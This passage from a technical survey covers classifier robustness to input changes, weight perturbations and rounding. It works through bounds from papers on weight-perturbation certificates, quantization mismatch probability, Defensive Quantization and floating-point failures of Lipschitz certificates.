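probability that ‖F(x′) − F(x)‖ ≤ k ‖x′ − x‖, given that ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r, is at least 1 − p

Here k limits the slope, r is the radius within which two inputs count as close, and p is the share of close pairs allowed to violate the limit. For example, suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the score is flat except for a rise from 0 to 1 over a width of 0.001. The score's Lipschitz constant is 1,000. With k = 10 and r = 0.01, only about 0.6% of close pairs violate the limit, because most pairs lie entirely on one side of the rise. The function therefore satisfies the definition with p = 1%, although an adversary could easily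 exploit the rise.

Their algorithm places two copies of the network side by side and works backwards from the violation to find regions that contain every violating pair, possibly along with pairs that don't violate the definition. It then samples within those regions and weights each sample by how likely that pair is. The total estimates the probability of a violation, so a positive answer is partly statistical. The 2019 paper has no experiments. *Distribution and Clusters Approximations as Abstract Domains in Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation* (2026) continues this work with two new approximations for analysing networks probabilistically.

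The definition fits images poorly, because two random photographs are almost never within a small distance of each other. The few pairs that are would mostly be near-duplicates, from which we can learn little about sensor noise. Drawing x from the data and x′ at random from a ball around it would avoid this problem. When the property is the Lipschitz inequality, constraint accuracy measures how often it holds for pairs drawn this way.

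## Robustness to changes in the weights

Rounding, memory faults and tampering can change a network's weights while its inputs stay the same. *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) cites attacks that flip individual bits of the stored weights to cause wrong predictions.

Robustness to such changes has a measure similar to the boundary distance. Let θ be the list of all the network's parameters, including biases. At an input x, define

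Δ_θ(x) = the smallest ‖Δθ‖ for which changing θ to θ + Δθ alters the decision at x

Here the input stays fixed and the decision boundary moves until it reaches x.

In the running example, s = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, the parameters are 3, 4 and −5. At (2, 1), changing them by a, b and c changes s by 2a + b + c, so s changes fastest along the direction (2, 1, 1), which has length √6. The smallest change that lowers s from 5 to zero therefore has L2 size 5/√6, or about 2.04. It lowers the first weight by 1.67 and the other two parameters by 0.83 each. Under the L-infinity norm, the smallest change has size 5/4 = 1.25.

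The boundary distance is s divided by the length of the weight vector, while Δ_θ is s divided by the length of the input with a 1 appended for the offset. Two inputs can therefore be equally far from the boundary but differ in their robustness to weight changes. At (−2, 4), s is also 5 and the boundary distance is also 1, but Δ_θ is only 5/√21, or about 1.09.

### From weight changes to input changes

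In a deep network, a weight change in one layer acts as an input change for the layers after it. Suppose a layer multiplies its input z by a matrix W. Changing W by ΔW changes the result by ΔW·z, which has L2 size at most ‖ΔW‖_F · ‖z‖₂. The Frobenius norm ‖ΔW‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If the rest of the network has Lipschitz constant K, the scores move by at most K · ‖ΔW‖_F · ‖z‖₂. With a score gap of m, the decision can't change as long as

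‖ΔW‖_F < m / (√2 · K · ‖z‖₂)

α can replace K if the later layers are α-robust at radius r around Wz and ‖ΔW‖_F · ‖z‖₂ is less than r.

### Identical functions with different weights

The Lipschitz constant and the boundary distance, like α_lim, are the same for networks that compute the same function with different weights. For example, 2·relu(2x) and 0.1·relu(40x) both equal 4x for positive x and 0 otherwise. Raising the outer weight by 0.05 turns the first into 4.1x and the second into 6x for positive x, a change twenty times as large.

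The second function is less sensitive than the first to its inner weight, but it is so sensitive to its outer weight that it is less robust overall. Suppose the classifier picks class A when the output is above 2. At x = 1, both functions output 4. The smallest L2 change to the two weights that alters the decision is about 0.83 for the first function, where both weights fall to √2, and about 0.05 for the second, where the outer weight is halved.

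Measuring each change relative to the weight it affects removes the difference, because a 1% change to either weight changes the output by 1% in both functions. Whether to use the absolute or the relative measure depends on the source of the error. Rounding, for example, is closer to a relative change if the rounding step grows with the layer's largest weight.

### Certified regions of weights

Weng and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations*, compute a region around the trained weights within which the prediction at a given input provably stays the same. This region gives a lower bound on Δ_θ, just as a certified radius gives one on the boundary distance. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, regard this work as the closest earlier work to their own multi-layer bound. According to Tsai and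 colleagues, the method needs an additional optimisation step and so takes more computation than their own bounds. It can be combined with interval bound propagation during training.

Interval bound propagation replaces each uncertain number with a range and carries the ranges through the network. If both weights in 2·relu(2x) can change by up to 0.5, then at x = 1 the ReLU's output lies between 1.5 and 2.5. Multiplying by the outer weight, which has the same range, gives an output between 2.25 and 6.25, above the threshold of 2. The lower bound stays above 2 for changes up to about 0.59 per weight, but only up to about 0.05 for 0.1·relu(40x), which computes the same function.

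These limits are exact because the network has a single path. In wider networks, several units depend on the same earlier values, and treating their errors as independent makes the ranges too wide.

### How errors grow from layer to layer

Tsai and colleagues give an explicit formula for networks whose activation function is non-negative, never decreases and has a slope of at most 1, such as ReLU. Each weight in one layer may change by up to ε. If z is that layer's input, each of its sums changes by at most ε times ‖z‖₁, the sum of the absolute values in z. Each later hidden layer multiplies the largest error by at most R, its largest row sum of absolute weights, which is its Lipschitz constant in the L-infinity norm. The lead of class i over class j therefore changes by at most

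ε · ‖z‖₁ · (the product of R over the later hidden layers) · ‖w_i − w_j‖₁

where w_i and w_j are the two classes' weights in the last layer.

For example, let ε = 0.01 and let the values in z add up to 20, so that each sum changes by at most 0.2. A hidden layer with R = 3 can increase the error to 0.6. If the absolute differences between the two classes' last-layer weights add up to 4, the lead changes by at most 2.4, so a lead of 2.5 cannot be reversed. A change to the last layer can change the lead by up to 2ε‖z‖₁, because one class's weights can fall while the other's rise.

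When every layer changes, the theorem adds up the layers' errors. It also allows for larger values of z, since earlier errors affect them. To find the largest possible values, it raises every weight by ε, except in the first layer, where it moves each weight in the direction that increases the sum. This rule can fail when a middle layer has negative weights, because lowering an earlier unit may then raise a later one.

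The problem appears in a small network where an input of 1 feeds two hidden units with weights of 1, and a third unit in the next layer adds their values with weights −1 and 2. With ε = 0.1, the rule gives both hidden units the value 1.1, so the third gets −0.9 · 1.1 + 2.1 · 1.1 = 1.32. Lowering the first hidden unit to 0.9 raises the third to 1.50. If two classes have the same last-layer weight on the third unit, the theorem limits the change in one class's lead over the other to 0.264, but the lead can change by 0.30. The multi-layer formula is therefore not a valid certificate for such networks, though interval bounds on each unit would fix it. The single-layer formulas are unaffected.

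### Training against weight changes

The usual recipe for adversarial training, minimising the loss under the worst perturbation, is awkward for weights because the minimisation and the maximisation both act on the same parameters. Tsai and colleagues use their bound instead. They minimise

cross-entropy + λ · (the largest bound on any change in the correct class's lead) + μ · (the sum over layers of the largest row sum and the largest column sum of absolute weights)

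The last term comes from a separate theorem, in which large weight norms widen the gap between training and test performance under weight changes. The term can also distinguish networks that compute the same function, such as 2·relu(2x) and 0.1·relu(40x). Its sum is 8 for the first and 80.2 for the second, so training favours the first. The flawed multi-layer formula can still be useful as a training penalty, which doesn't have to be a valid bound.

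They tested the loss on a four-layer MNIST network with a gradient attack on the weights. The attack takes 200 steps and keeps each weight within a fixed distance of its trained value. The table gives the accuracy on test images.

| Largest change to each weight | Standard training | Proposed loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 70.3% | 80.3% |
| 0.005 | 19.0% | 50.2% |
| 0.01 | 9.7% | 39.8% |
| 0.02 | 8.9% | 39.6% |

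The improvement is large, but the attack may have missed more damaging weight changes. Raising the allowed change from 0.01 to 0.02 barely lowered the second network's accuracy, which suggests that the search stalled. The experiments also don't measure how much the results vary between training runs. Direct adversarial training on the weights gave accuracies of only 10–14% at every attack size. That is close to guessing, so the training itself probably failed, and the comparison is weak evidence about the method.

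Comparing networks under weight changes of a fixed absolute size can also mislead. Because these networks have no biases, doubling all the weights multiplies every score by the same factor and preserves every decision, but the network then tolerates weight changes twice as large. This effect can't explain the advantage of the proposed loss, because that loss made the weights cluster more tightly around zero.

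A convolutional network on CIFAR-10 had a clearer trade-off. With standard training, accuracy fell from 58.7% to 13.1% when each weight could change by 0.001. With one setting of the proposed loss, it fell from 47.3% to 36.8%. That setting therefore lowered ordinary accuracy by about 11 percentage points and raised accuracy under attack by about 24.

### The exact smallest change in one layer

Evans and Tanner derive the smallest change to a single layer that produces a chosen new list of scores. Let the layer receive z and output v = Wz. Suppose the later layers would produce the chosen scores if they received v′ instead. The weight change must satisfy ΔW·z = v′ − v, and since ‖ΔW·z‖₂ is at most ‖ΔW‖_F · ‖z‖₂, its size is at least ‖v′ − v‖₂ / ‖z‖₂. The change

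ΔW = (v′ − v)zᵀ / ‖z‖₂²

has exactly this size. In the running example z is (2, 1, 1) and s has to change by −5, which again gives 5/√6.

The theorem requires the later layers to be locally invertible because finding v′ involves running them backwards. ReLU layers are locally invertible only in some cases, such as when the relevant units stay on and the weight matrices are invertible. Otherwise, any v′ that leads to the chosen scores still gives a weight change that produces them, but it may not be the smallest.

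The formula is exact for a chosen list of scores, but many different lists would change the decision. In their experiment, Evans and Tanner lower the top score and raise the runner-up by equal amounts until they just cross. This is the smallest change to the scores that alters the decision, but it may not require the smallest change to the weights. Suppose the later layers multiply the first entry of v by 10 to get class A's score and use the second entry as class B's score. If v = (0.5, 0), the scores are 5 and 0. Making both scores 2.5 requires moving v by about 2.51, whereas lowering A's score to 0 requires moving it by only 0.5. For layers before the last, the formula with a fixed target therefore gives only an upper bound on the smallest change that alters the decision.

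They tested the formula on a five-layer network that sorts points in the plane into four classes. For one point, the formula gave 0.421 for the first layer, 0.198 and 0.151 for the next two, and about 0.10 for the last two. They then searched for small changes by retraining one layer at a time with a penalty on the size of the change. No successful change was smaller than the formula's value. In the last two layers, the smallest successful change was within 7% of that value. In the first three, the smallest successful changes were 0.566, 0.654 and 0.264, so a better search or another target might have found a successful change below the formula's value.

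The theorem also covers changing the scores for one input while preserving them for others, which can require a much larger parameter change. In the running example, moving the boundary to (2, 1) requires a change of size 2.04. Also keeping s the same at (2.1, 1) raises this to about 89.5, because any parameter change affects the scores at the two inputs almost identically.

### Changes in several layers

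No closed formula gives the smallest change spread over several layers. Evans and Tanner prove that allowing more layers to change never increases this minimum, since the extra layers can stay as they were. For 2·relu(2x) with the threshold at 2, the smallest change is 1 if only the outer weight changes and 0.83 if both weights do. In a ten-layer network without nonlinear activations, the changes they found by retraining also got smaller as they unfroze more layers.

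Their general lower bound has the same form as the guarantee for input changes. Let L_θ be the Lipschitz constant of the scores as a function of the parameters, with the input fixed. In the L2 norm, a change can alter a correct decision only if

‖Δθ‖₂ ≥ m / (√2 · L_θ)

If the two scores in the running example have separate parameters, L_θ = √6 and the bound at (2, 1) is 5/√12, or about 1.44. The bound is exact, and it is lower than 2.04 because six parameters can now change instead of three.

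For networks with several adjustable layers, L_θ is usually infinite. For example, if a network multiplies its input by weights a and b, its slope with respect to a grows without limit as b increases. A valid bound therefore has to use the largest slope within a limited region of parameters. For larger networks, Evans and Tanner estimate L_θ from the slope at the trained weights, which can overestimate the safe radius. Suppose s = 6 − ab and a = b = 2, so that s = 2. The slope there is √8, which gives an estimated radius of 2/√8 ≈ 0.71. But raising both weights to √6, a change of only 0.64, brings s to zero.

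The problem doesn't arise when only one layer of a linear network changes, because the scores are then a linear function of that layer's weights. In the ten-layer experiment, the single-layer bound stayed below the changes found by retraining and followed a similar trend from layer to layer. This agreement is weaker evidence about nonlinear networks, where the later layers' Lipschitz constant is much harder to calculate.

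Evans and Tanner also applied both approaches to Phi-2, a language model, by replacing weight matrices with lower-rank ones. On the samples they tried, a linear approximation to the exact formula suggested that the rank could fall from 2,560 to about 1,900 without changing the output. The Lipschitz-based estimate allowed a smaller reduction, to about 2,100. They describe the 1,900 figure as a sensitivity estimate, not a certificate.

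### Changing learned probabilities

Some classifiers have probabilities as their parameters. A generative classifier learns a joint probability p(c, f) for every combination of a class c and a list of features f, then picks the class with the highest p(c, f). Detavernier and De Bock (2025), in *Robustness quantification*, measure how far these probabilities can change before the prediction does. They replace p with

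(1 − ε)p + εp*

where p* is any other probability distribution. The robustness value is the smallest ε for which some p* makes another class at least tie.

The worst p* puts all its probability on the runner-up class together with the observed features. If g is the difference between the two highest joint probabilities, the two classes tie when (1 − ε)g = ε, so the robustness value is g/(1 + g). For example, joint probabilities of 0.32 and 0.02 give 0.30/1.30, or about 0.23. The value depends only on this score gap. It needs no Lipschitz constant because probabilities must add up to 1, which rules out the rescaling that made weight changes hard to compare.

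But the value also depends on how common the features are. Adding more features makes each exact combination rarer, which shrinks g even if every feature supports the prediction. Detavernier and De Bock therefore define a second value for naive Bayes classifiers, which treat the features as independent within each class. It mixes a fraction ε of another distribution into the class probabilities and into each feature's probabilities separately. With t = ε/(1 − ε), the prediction ĉ first ties with a rival class c when

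(p(c) + t) · (p(f₁|c) + t) · … · (p(f_N|c) + t) = p(ĉ, f)

Suppose two classes are equally common and each observed feature has probability 0.8 in class A and 0.2 in class B. With two features, the first value is 0.23 and the second is 0.28. With ten, the evidence favours A by about a million to one, yet the first value falls to 0.05 while the second rises to 0.35. The second value fits the idea of parameter robustness better because it is based on changing the numbers the classifier learned while keeping its structure. The first also allows distributions in which the features aren't independent.

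Their experiments used artificial data with three classes and four features. They conclude that the robustness values remained good indicators of which predictions to trust when the training set was small or came from a different distribution, while uncertainty measures got worse.

*Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2026) extends the definition to any family of nested sets of distributions. The robustness value is the size at which the set first contains a distribution that changes the prediction. One can compute it by enlarging the set until the predicted class's smallest possible lead over some rival class reaches zero. The paper also applies the definition to generative forests, which combine decision trees into one joint distribution. On benchmark data, predictions with higher robustness values again tended to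 be correct more often.

### Inputs and weights together

A joint definition requires the decision to stay the same under every combination of an input change of size up to r and a weight change of size up to ρ. *Adversarial weight perturbation helps robust generalization* (Wu, Xia and Wang, 2020) uses both kinds of change in training. As Tsai and colleagues describe it, the method first finds adversarial inputs and then finds a weight change that increases the loss on those inputs. It is meant to improve robustness to input changes on new data, but the search doesn't certify robustness.

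The layer argument gives a joint guarantee if only one layer's weights change. Let J be the Lipschitz constant of the layers before it, K that of the layers after it and L that of the whole unaltered network. The input change moves the scores by at most Lr and increases the size of z by at most Jr. The weight change then moves the scores by at most K(‖z‖₂ + Jr)ρ. The decision is safe if

√2 · (Lr + K(‖z‖₂ + Jr)ρ) < m

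The term KJrρ appears only when the input and the weights both change, because the altered weights then multiply an altered input. Separate guarantees for inputs and weights therefore can't simply be combined.

For the single score s in the running example, the condition at (2, 1) is 5r + (√6 + r)ρ < 5. If the input changes by up to r = 0.5, this guarantees the same decision for weight changes ρ of up to about 0.85. The guarantee is conservative, because the smallest weight change that alters the decision somewhere within 0.5 of (2, 1) is about 1.20. When the input stays fixed, a weight change of 2.04 is needed.

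## Rounding of inputs and weights

Rounding with step Δ changes each input or weight by at most Δ/2 if no value is clipped. The classifier's decision therefore can't change if Δ/2 is less than the size of the smallest L-infinity perturbation that could change it.

### Steps that are always safe

In the running example, s = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 equals 5 at (2, 1). Rounding the inputs with step Δ lowers s by at most (3 + 4) · Δ/2, so any step below 10/7, or about 1.43, keeps s positive. Rounding the two weights and the offset with step Δ lowers s by at most (2 + 1 + 1) · Δ/2, so any step below 2.5 keeps s positive.

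These limits hold only when one of the two is rounded. If both are, each weight error also multiplies an input error, and s can fall by up to

7 · Δ_x/2 + 4 · Δ_w/2 + 2 · (Δ_x/2) · (Δ_w/2)

where Δ_x is the input step and Δ_w the weight step. If the two steps are equal, they have to be below about 0.84.

The limits assume the worst position of the grid. On a grid that contains zero, rounding only the input doesn't change the decision at (2, 1) until the step reaches about 4. If an adversary can alter the input before rounding, the attack and the rounding error can add up, so the attack size plus Δ/2 must stay below the distance to the boundary. With an L-infinity attack of size 0.5, the largest safe input step falls from 1.43 to 0.43.

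For a deep network, a certified radius can replace the distance to the boundary. An L2 radius has to exceed √d · Δ/2, because rounding can move all d coordinates by Δ/2 at once. The common CIFAR-10 radius of 36/255 therefore covers rounding steps of only about 1.3 brightness levels or less.

Rounding errors in the logits are easier to tolerate. If the winning class has a probability of 60%, the runner-up has at most 40%, so their logits differ by at least ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Each logit can be wrong by up to 0.2 without changing which class wins. *A Framework for Semi-Automatic Precision and Accuracy Analysis* (2020) gives a stricter limit of about 0.0165 for the same case. Neither limit depends on the number of classes, and a grid step of about 1/64 meets the stricter one.

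### The probability that rounding changes a decision

Rounding errors rarely all point in the harmful direction. *Understanding the Energy and Precision Requirements for Online Learning* (Sakr, Patil and colleagues, 2016) therefore bounds the "mismatch probability", the probability that a linear classifier and its rounded version predict different labels.

They treat each rounding error as a random number spread evenly between −Δ/2 and Δ/2. Such a number has mean 0 and variance Δ²/12. Let q_x, q_w and q_b be the errors in the input, the weights and the offset. Ignoring the product of two errors, s = w·x + b changes by

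w·q_x + x·q_w + q_b

If the errors are independent, their variances add up, and this change has variance

(Δ_x² ‖w‖₂² + Δ_w² (‖x‖₂² + 1)) / 12

The decision changes only if the error is larger than |s| and has the opposite sign. Chebyshev's inequality limits the probability that a random quantity with mean 0 exceeds |s| in size to its variance divided by s². The error is equally likely to be positive or negative, which halves the limit. Averaging over the inputs gives

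mismatch probability ≤ the average of (Δ_x² ‖w‖₂² + Δ_w² (‖x‖₂² + 1)) / (24 s²)

The first term comes from rounding the input and grows with the size of the weights, while the second comes from rounding the weights and grows with the size of the input. The 1 in the second term comes from the offset. Adding one bit to the input or the weights halves the corresponding rounding step, which divides that term by four.

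Because the squared margin s² is in the denominator, each term compares a rounding step with a distance. The boundary distance is |s|/‖w‖₂, so the first term is Δ_x² divided by 24 times the squared boundary distance. The second term has the same form, but uses the size of the smallest weight change that alters the decision instead of the boundary distance. At (2, 1) these distances are 1 and 2.04. With both steps equal to 0.5, the bound is (0.25/1 + 0.25/4.17)/24, or about 0.013.

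Inputs near the boundary dominate the average of 1/s². An input with s = 0.1 contributes as much as 2,500 inputs with s = 5. If the density of inputs stays positive up to the boundary, the average is infinite and the bound is useless, even though the true probability is small for small steps. On a finite dataset the bound is finite, but a single input can determine it.

Accuracy can't fall by more than the mismatch probability, because the decision has changed for every newly misclassified input. It may fall by much less, as it did in Kiseleva's six-bit network.

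### Independent errors and worst cases

Rounding is deterministic. At (2, 1) with both steps equal to 0.5, all the inputs and weights are already on a grid that contains zero, so rounding doesn't change them. Even on the worst grid, s would fall by at most 2.875 and stay positive. The true mismatch probability is therefore zero, so the worst-case calculation is more accurate here than the bound of 0.013.

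Assuming that rounding errors are independent is riskier when many values are equal, because equal values have equal errors. Suppose a score is the sum of 784 pixel values and the rounding step is 0.1. Independent errors would typically change the score by about 0.8, but if every pixel is 0.47, each rounds to 0.5 and the score rises by 23.5. Plain image backgrounds could produce errors of this kind. Weights raise a different problem because they are rounded once, so the same errors affect every input. The bound's probability is therefore partly an average over weight errors that a particular rounded network does not have.

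Sakr and colleagues say that assuming evenly spread errors is standard in signal processing. They tested their bounds on a breast cancer dataset. In simulations with six-bit weights, five bits per input were enough to keep the classification error at or below 6%. The probability bound also gave five bits, while the worst-case bound, which limits the error using vector lengths instead of absolute sums, gave four.

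A worst-case bound should normally be at least as high as the number of bits the data need. This one came out lower because it covers only points outside the SVM's margin, where |s| is at least 1, and because the plotted version uses the average length of the inputs instead of the largest. Sakr and colleagues advise using it with care. The bound also omits the product of two errors, so a strict guarantee would need an extra term.

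The average-case approach is most useful with many inputs. If N inputs have weights of equal size and only the inputs are rounded, the worst-case limit on the step shrinks as 1/N, while the limit for a 1% mismatch probability shrinks as 1/√N. With 784 inputs, the average-case limit is about seven times larger, which saves almost three bits per input. With fewer than about 17 inputs, the worst-case limit is larger.

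### The same bound for deep networks

Sakr, Kim and Shanbhag (2017), in *Analytical Guarantees on Numerical Precision of Deep Neural Networks*, extend the analysis to deep networks. A small error in an intermediate value changes the scores by roughly the error times the slope of the scores with respect to that value. Let m_j be the predicted class's lead over class j. Let A_j be the sum of the squared slopes of m_j with respect to all the rounded inputs and intermediate values, and W_j the same sum for the weights. Applying Chebyshev's inequality to each rival class and adding up the results gives

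mismatch probability ≤ the average over inputs of the sum over j of (Δ_A² A_j + Δ_W² W_j) / (24 m_j²)

where Δ_A and Δ_W are the steps for the values and the weights. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes slopes during training, also provides the slopes for this formula, so an engineer can choose the number of bits without simulating every option.

The factors that multiply the squared steps are called noise gains. *Per-Tensor Fixed-Point Quantization of the Back-Propagation Algorithm* (Sakr and Shanbhag, 2018) gives each layer enough bits that all layers contribute about equally to the mismatch probability. A layer whose noise gain is 16 times the smallest gets two extra bits, because two bits divide the squared step by 16. With a target mismatch probability of 1%, two ordinary convolutional networks needed fewer weight bits in later layers, while two residual networks needed about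 the same number throughout. All four networks stayed within 0.56 percentage points of their unrounded accuracy.

The deep bound uses slopes at the unrounded values, so it can miss a nearby change in slope. Suppose s(x) = 1 − 20 · relu(x − 0.15). At x = 0.13, s is 1 and its slope is 0, so the bound gives no risk from rounding the input. But with a rounding step of 0.25, x rounds to 0.25 and s falls to −1. The bound is therefore reliable only if the steps are small enough for the network to remain nearly linear between the original and rounded values.

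### How rounding errors grow through layers

Each layer amplifies or shrinks the errors it receives and adds its own. Let e be the L2 size of the error in a layer's input z. If rounding changes the layer's weights from W to W + ΔW and then rounds its n outputs with step Δ, the error after the layer is at most

‖W + ΔW‖ · e + ‖ΔW‖ · ‖z‖₂ + √n · Δ/2

where ‖W + ΔW‖ and ‖ΔW‖ are spectral norms. The first term is the amplified old error, and the other two are new.

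Suppose each of ten layers adds an error of 0.01. If every layer has a spectral norm of 2 after rounding, the final error can reach 10.2. With a norm of 1 it can reach only 0.1, and with a norm of 0.5 it stays below 0.02.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness in Weight-quantized Neural Networks* (2020) and *A Layer-wise Adversarial-aware Quantization Optimization for Improving Robustness* (2021) use ‖ΔW‖ to measure the damage rounding does to a layer. Both treat a value above 1 as a large loss and a value below 1 as a small one. The measure needs no input data, but a threshold of 1 has no general meaning. If ‖ΔW‖ is 0.5 and z has length 20, the layer's output can change by as much as 10, which may be far more than the score gap allows.

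Rounding intermediate values can remove a difference between two inputs or enlarge it. With a step of 1, the values 0.1 and 0.4 both round to 0, but 0.49 and 0.51 round to 0 and 1, so a difference of 0.02 becomes 1. Values on either side of 0.5 can be arbitrarily close and still round to 0 and 1, so the rounding function has no finite Lipschitz constant.

### Defensive Quantization

Lin, Gan and Han (2019) measured this effect on adversarial images in *Defensive Quantization*. They rounded the output of a CIFAR-10 network's first convolutional layer to three bits and compared the results for 128 images and their attacked versions. Rounding brought each pair of outputs closer together when the attack changed each pixel by up to about 3 of 255 brightness levels, but pushed them further apart for larger attacks. In deeper layers the differences had already grown, so rounding tended to enlarge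 them further, especially with few bits.

Their remedy is to keep the differences small enough for rounding to remove them. Training minimises

cross-entropy + (β/2) · (the sum over layers of ‖WᵀW − I‖²)

where I is the identity matrix and β sets the strength of the penalty. As in Parseval training, the penalty keeps the layers' Lipschitz constants near 1.

The table shows accuracy under a single-step attack that changes each pixel by up to 8 brightness levels. The number of bits refers to the intermediate values.

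| Penalty β | 1 bit | 2 bits | 3 bits | 4 bits | 5 bits | Unrounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0% | 8.5% | 14.1% | 19.0% | 30.2% | 39.3% |
| 0.0003 | 43.2% | 41.1% | 40.1% | 39.8% | 39.3% | 41.8% |
| 0.0006 | 48.3% | 47.9% | 43.8% | 43.9% | 44.6% | 45.7% |
| 0.001 | 51.3% | 50.4% | 51.3% | 49.8% | 51.8% | 49.1% |

Without the penalty, rounding to five bits left accuracy on unaltered images almost the same, at 94.7% compared with 94.8%, but lowered accuracy under attack by 9.1 percentage points. Testing a rounded network only on unaltered images would miss this loss. With the two weaker penalties, rounding still lowered accuracy under attack at some bit widths, by up to 2.5 points. With the strongest penalty in the table, rounding raised it at every bit width, by at most 2.7 points. Most of the improvement came from the penalty itself, which raised the unrounded network's accuracy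 under attack from 39.3% to 49.1%.

The improvement was much smaller under a stronger, multi-step attack of the same size. A network with one-bit values and β = 0.002 classified 4% of images correctly, compared with 1% for an ordinary unrounded network. Defensive Quantization helped more when combined with adversarial training, raising accuracy under this attack from 43% to 50%.

Attacks on rounded networks are also hard to evaluate. The rounding function is flat except at its jumps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and gives gradient attacks no direction. When computing gradients, Lin and colleagues treat rounding as if it left values unchanged. They also check for gradient masking with images made to attack a separate network. They report that their method consistently improved robustness to these images, but their CIFAR-10 results contradict this. Without adversarial training, the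 method lowered accuracy on multi-step attack images of size 8 from 64% to 50%.

The same check exposed a problem with an earlier defence that rounds values after a tanh function. After adversarial training, a network with this defence had 71.0% accuracy under a direct attack but only 61.6% on images made to attack another network. A direct attack has more information and should lower accuracy more, so the 71.0% probably reflects masked gradients. The unrounded network showed the expected pattern, with 50.5% under the direct attack and 65.6% on the images made for another network.

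### More bits without more robustness

Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020) found that using more bits does not always make a network more robust. The last three rows of the table are consistent with this, although some of the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

For example, a classifier with one input might choose class A if the rounded input is above 0.6. If an adversary can move an input of 0.9 by up to 0.28, the altered input lies between 0.62 and 1.18.

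| Step | Lowest altered input after rounding | Can the adversary change the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 0.125 | 0.625 | No |
| Unrounded | 0.62 | No |

Each halving of the step adds a bit. The classifier is robust at this input on the coarsest grid, not robust with one or two more bits, and robust again with three more. The worst-case error shrinks with every bit, but the actual error depends on where the grid points fall relative to the boundary. Testing a network at one bit width therefore doesn't establish its robustness at another.

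Once a worst-case condition guarantees a property, however, enough extra bits will preserve it. Li, Leong and Chaffey (2026), in *Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks*, give such a condition for networks that repeat a single layer until its values settle. The layer has a stability margin μ, computed from its weight matrix, and a positive μ ensures that the values converge to a unique result. (This μ is unrelated to the score gap and the boundary distance.) Rounding lowers μ by at most ‖ΔW‖, so convergence is safe if ‖ΔW‖ < μ. The settled values then move by at most a fraction

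‖ΔW‖ / (μ − ‖ΔW‖)

of their original length. In an MNIST network with μ = 0.227, eight-bit rounding gave ‖ΔW‖ = 0.035, so the limit was 18%. The measured change was much smaller. Rounding the trained weights to three or four bits stopped the network from converging, while five or more bits preserved convergence. Training with rounding in place made four bits sufficient.

Convergence alone doesn't guarantee that the decision stays the same, so one must also multiply the largest possible movement by the output layer's Lipschitz constant and compare the result with the score gap, as in the earlier guarantees.

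### Certificates that fail in floating-point arithmetic

Certificates based on a score gap and a Lipschitz constant assume exact real numbers, but most networks run in floating-point arithmetic. This format stores a fixed number of significant binary digits and a power of two, so the spacing between representable numbers grows with their size. In the common format float32, which has 24 significant binary digits, the spacing is about 0.0000001 near 1 but 0.0625 near a million. Adding 0.01 to 1,000,000 in float32 therefore gives 1,000,000, and then subtracting 1,000,000 gives 0 instead of 0.01.

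Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, shows that such errors can make a certificate false. He tested the certifier whose code has a correctness proof in Dafny. It computes everything exactly, but its proof assumes that the network does too. For each of three networks run in float32, Murray found 30 certified inputs where the network gave a different class to another input within the certified radius. The radii were only about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶, but with float16, which has 11 significant binary digits, they reached 0.009.

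At the radii normally used for these networks, 0.141 to 0.3, a search found no false certificates for ordinary test images. However, an adversary who could choose the weights was able to cause them. Murray added a million to every value in the last hidden layer of an MNIST network and made the output layer subtract its effect. In exact arithmetic, the two changes almost cancel and the Lipschitz constants stay the same. In float32, the large values produce large rounding errors that remain after the subtraction. Accuracy hardly changed, at 98.33% compared with 98.40%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. Similar changes produced at least 204 false certificates for a Fashion-MNIST network and 370 for a CIFAR-10 network.

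A larger Lipschitz constant can't solve the problem, because two inputs can be almost identical and still round to outputs a fixed amount apart. Murray's repair keeps the constant for exact arithmetic and limits the rounding error separately. Let i be the winning class, with floating-point scores F̂, and let K_ij limit the slope of its exact lead over class j. The decision is safe within ε if, for every j,

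F̂_i(x) − F̂_j(x) − K_ij · ε − E_x − E_ε > 0

E_x bounds the rounding error in the lead at x, and E_ε bounds it at every input within ε of x. The proof starts with the floating-point lead at x and subtracts E_x to get a lower bound on the exact lead there. Subtracting K_ij · ε gives a lower bound on the exact lead at any other input in the ball, and subtracting E_ε gives one on the floating-point lead at that input. For example, if the computed lead is 5, K_ij is 5 and ε is 0.9, then E_x + E_ε has to be below 0.5.

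Murray computes the error limits layer by layer, multiplying the old error by roughly the layer's spectral norm and adding a new error. The new error grows with the size of the values in the layer, which is how the method detects the inflated weights. The method also checks that no value becomes too large for the format. The estimates of the spectral norms have to be upper bounds, so Murray uses an algorithm that approaches the norms from above, unlike the power method, which approaches them from below.

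The new certifier rejected every false certificate the searches had found, but it also rejects some valid ones. The table gives the share of test inputs certified for each network. The last column adds measurements taken before deployment by running the network in float64, a format with 53 significant binary digits.

| Network | Exact arithmetic assumed | Float32 certificate | With float64 measurements |
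|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 83.7% | 82.2% | 83.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.1% | 18.9% | 33.0% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.9% | 76.8% | 81.6% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 86.2% | 85.0% | 85.7% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 77.8% | 74.1% | 76.2% |

Murray attributes the large loss on CIFAR-10 to the size of the inputs relative to the certified radius. The length of a CIFAR-10 image is about 207 times the radius, compared with 35 times for an EMNIST image. The rounding allowance grows with the length of the input, while the allowance for input changes grows with the radius. The network's architecture doesn't explain the loss, because the 62-class EMNIST network, which recognises handwritten characters, has the same hidden layers and lost little.

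With float16, the method certifies no inputs because its bound on the relative error in a sum grows roughly with the number of terms and exceeds 100% for CIFAR-10's 3,072 inputs. The actual errors mostly cancel, so a float16 network may still be robust on inputs that the method can't certify.

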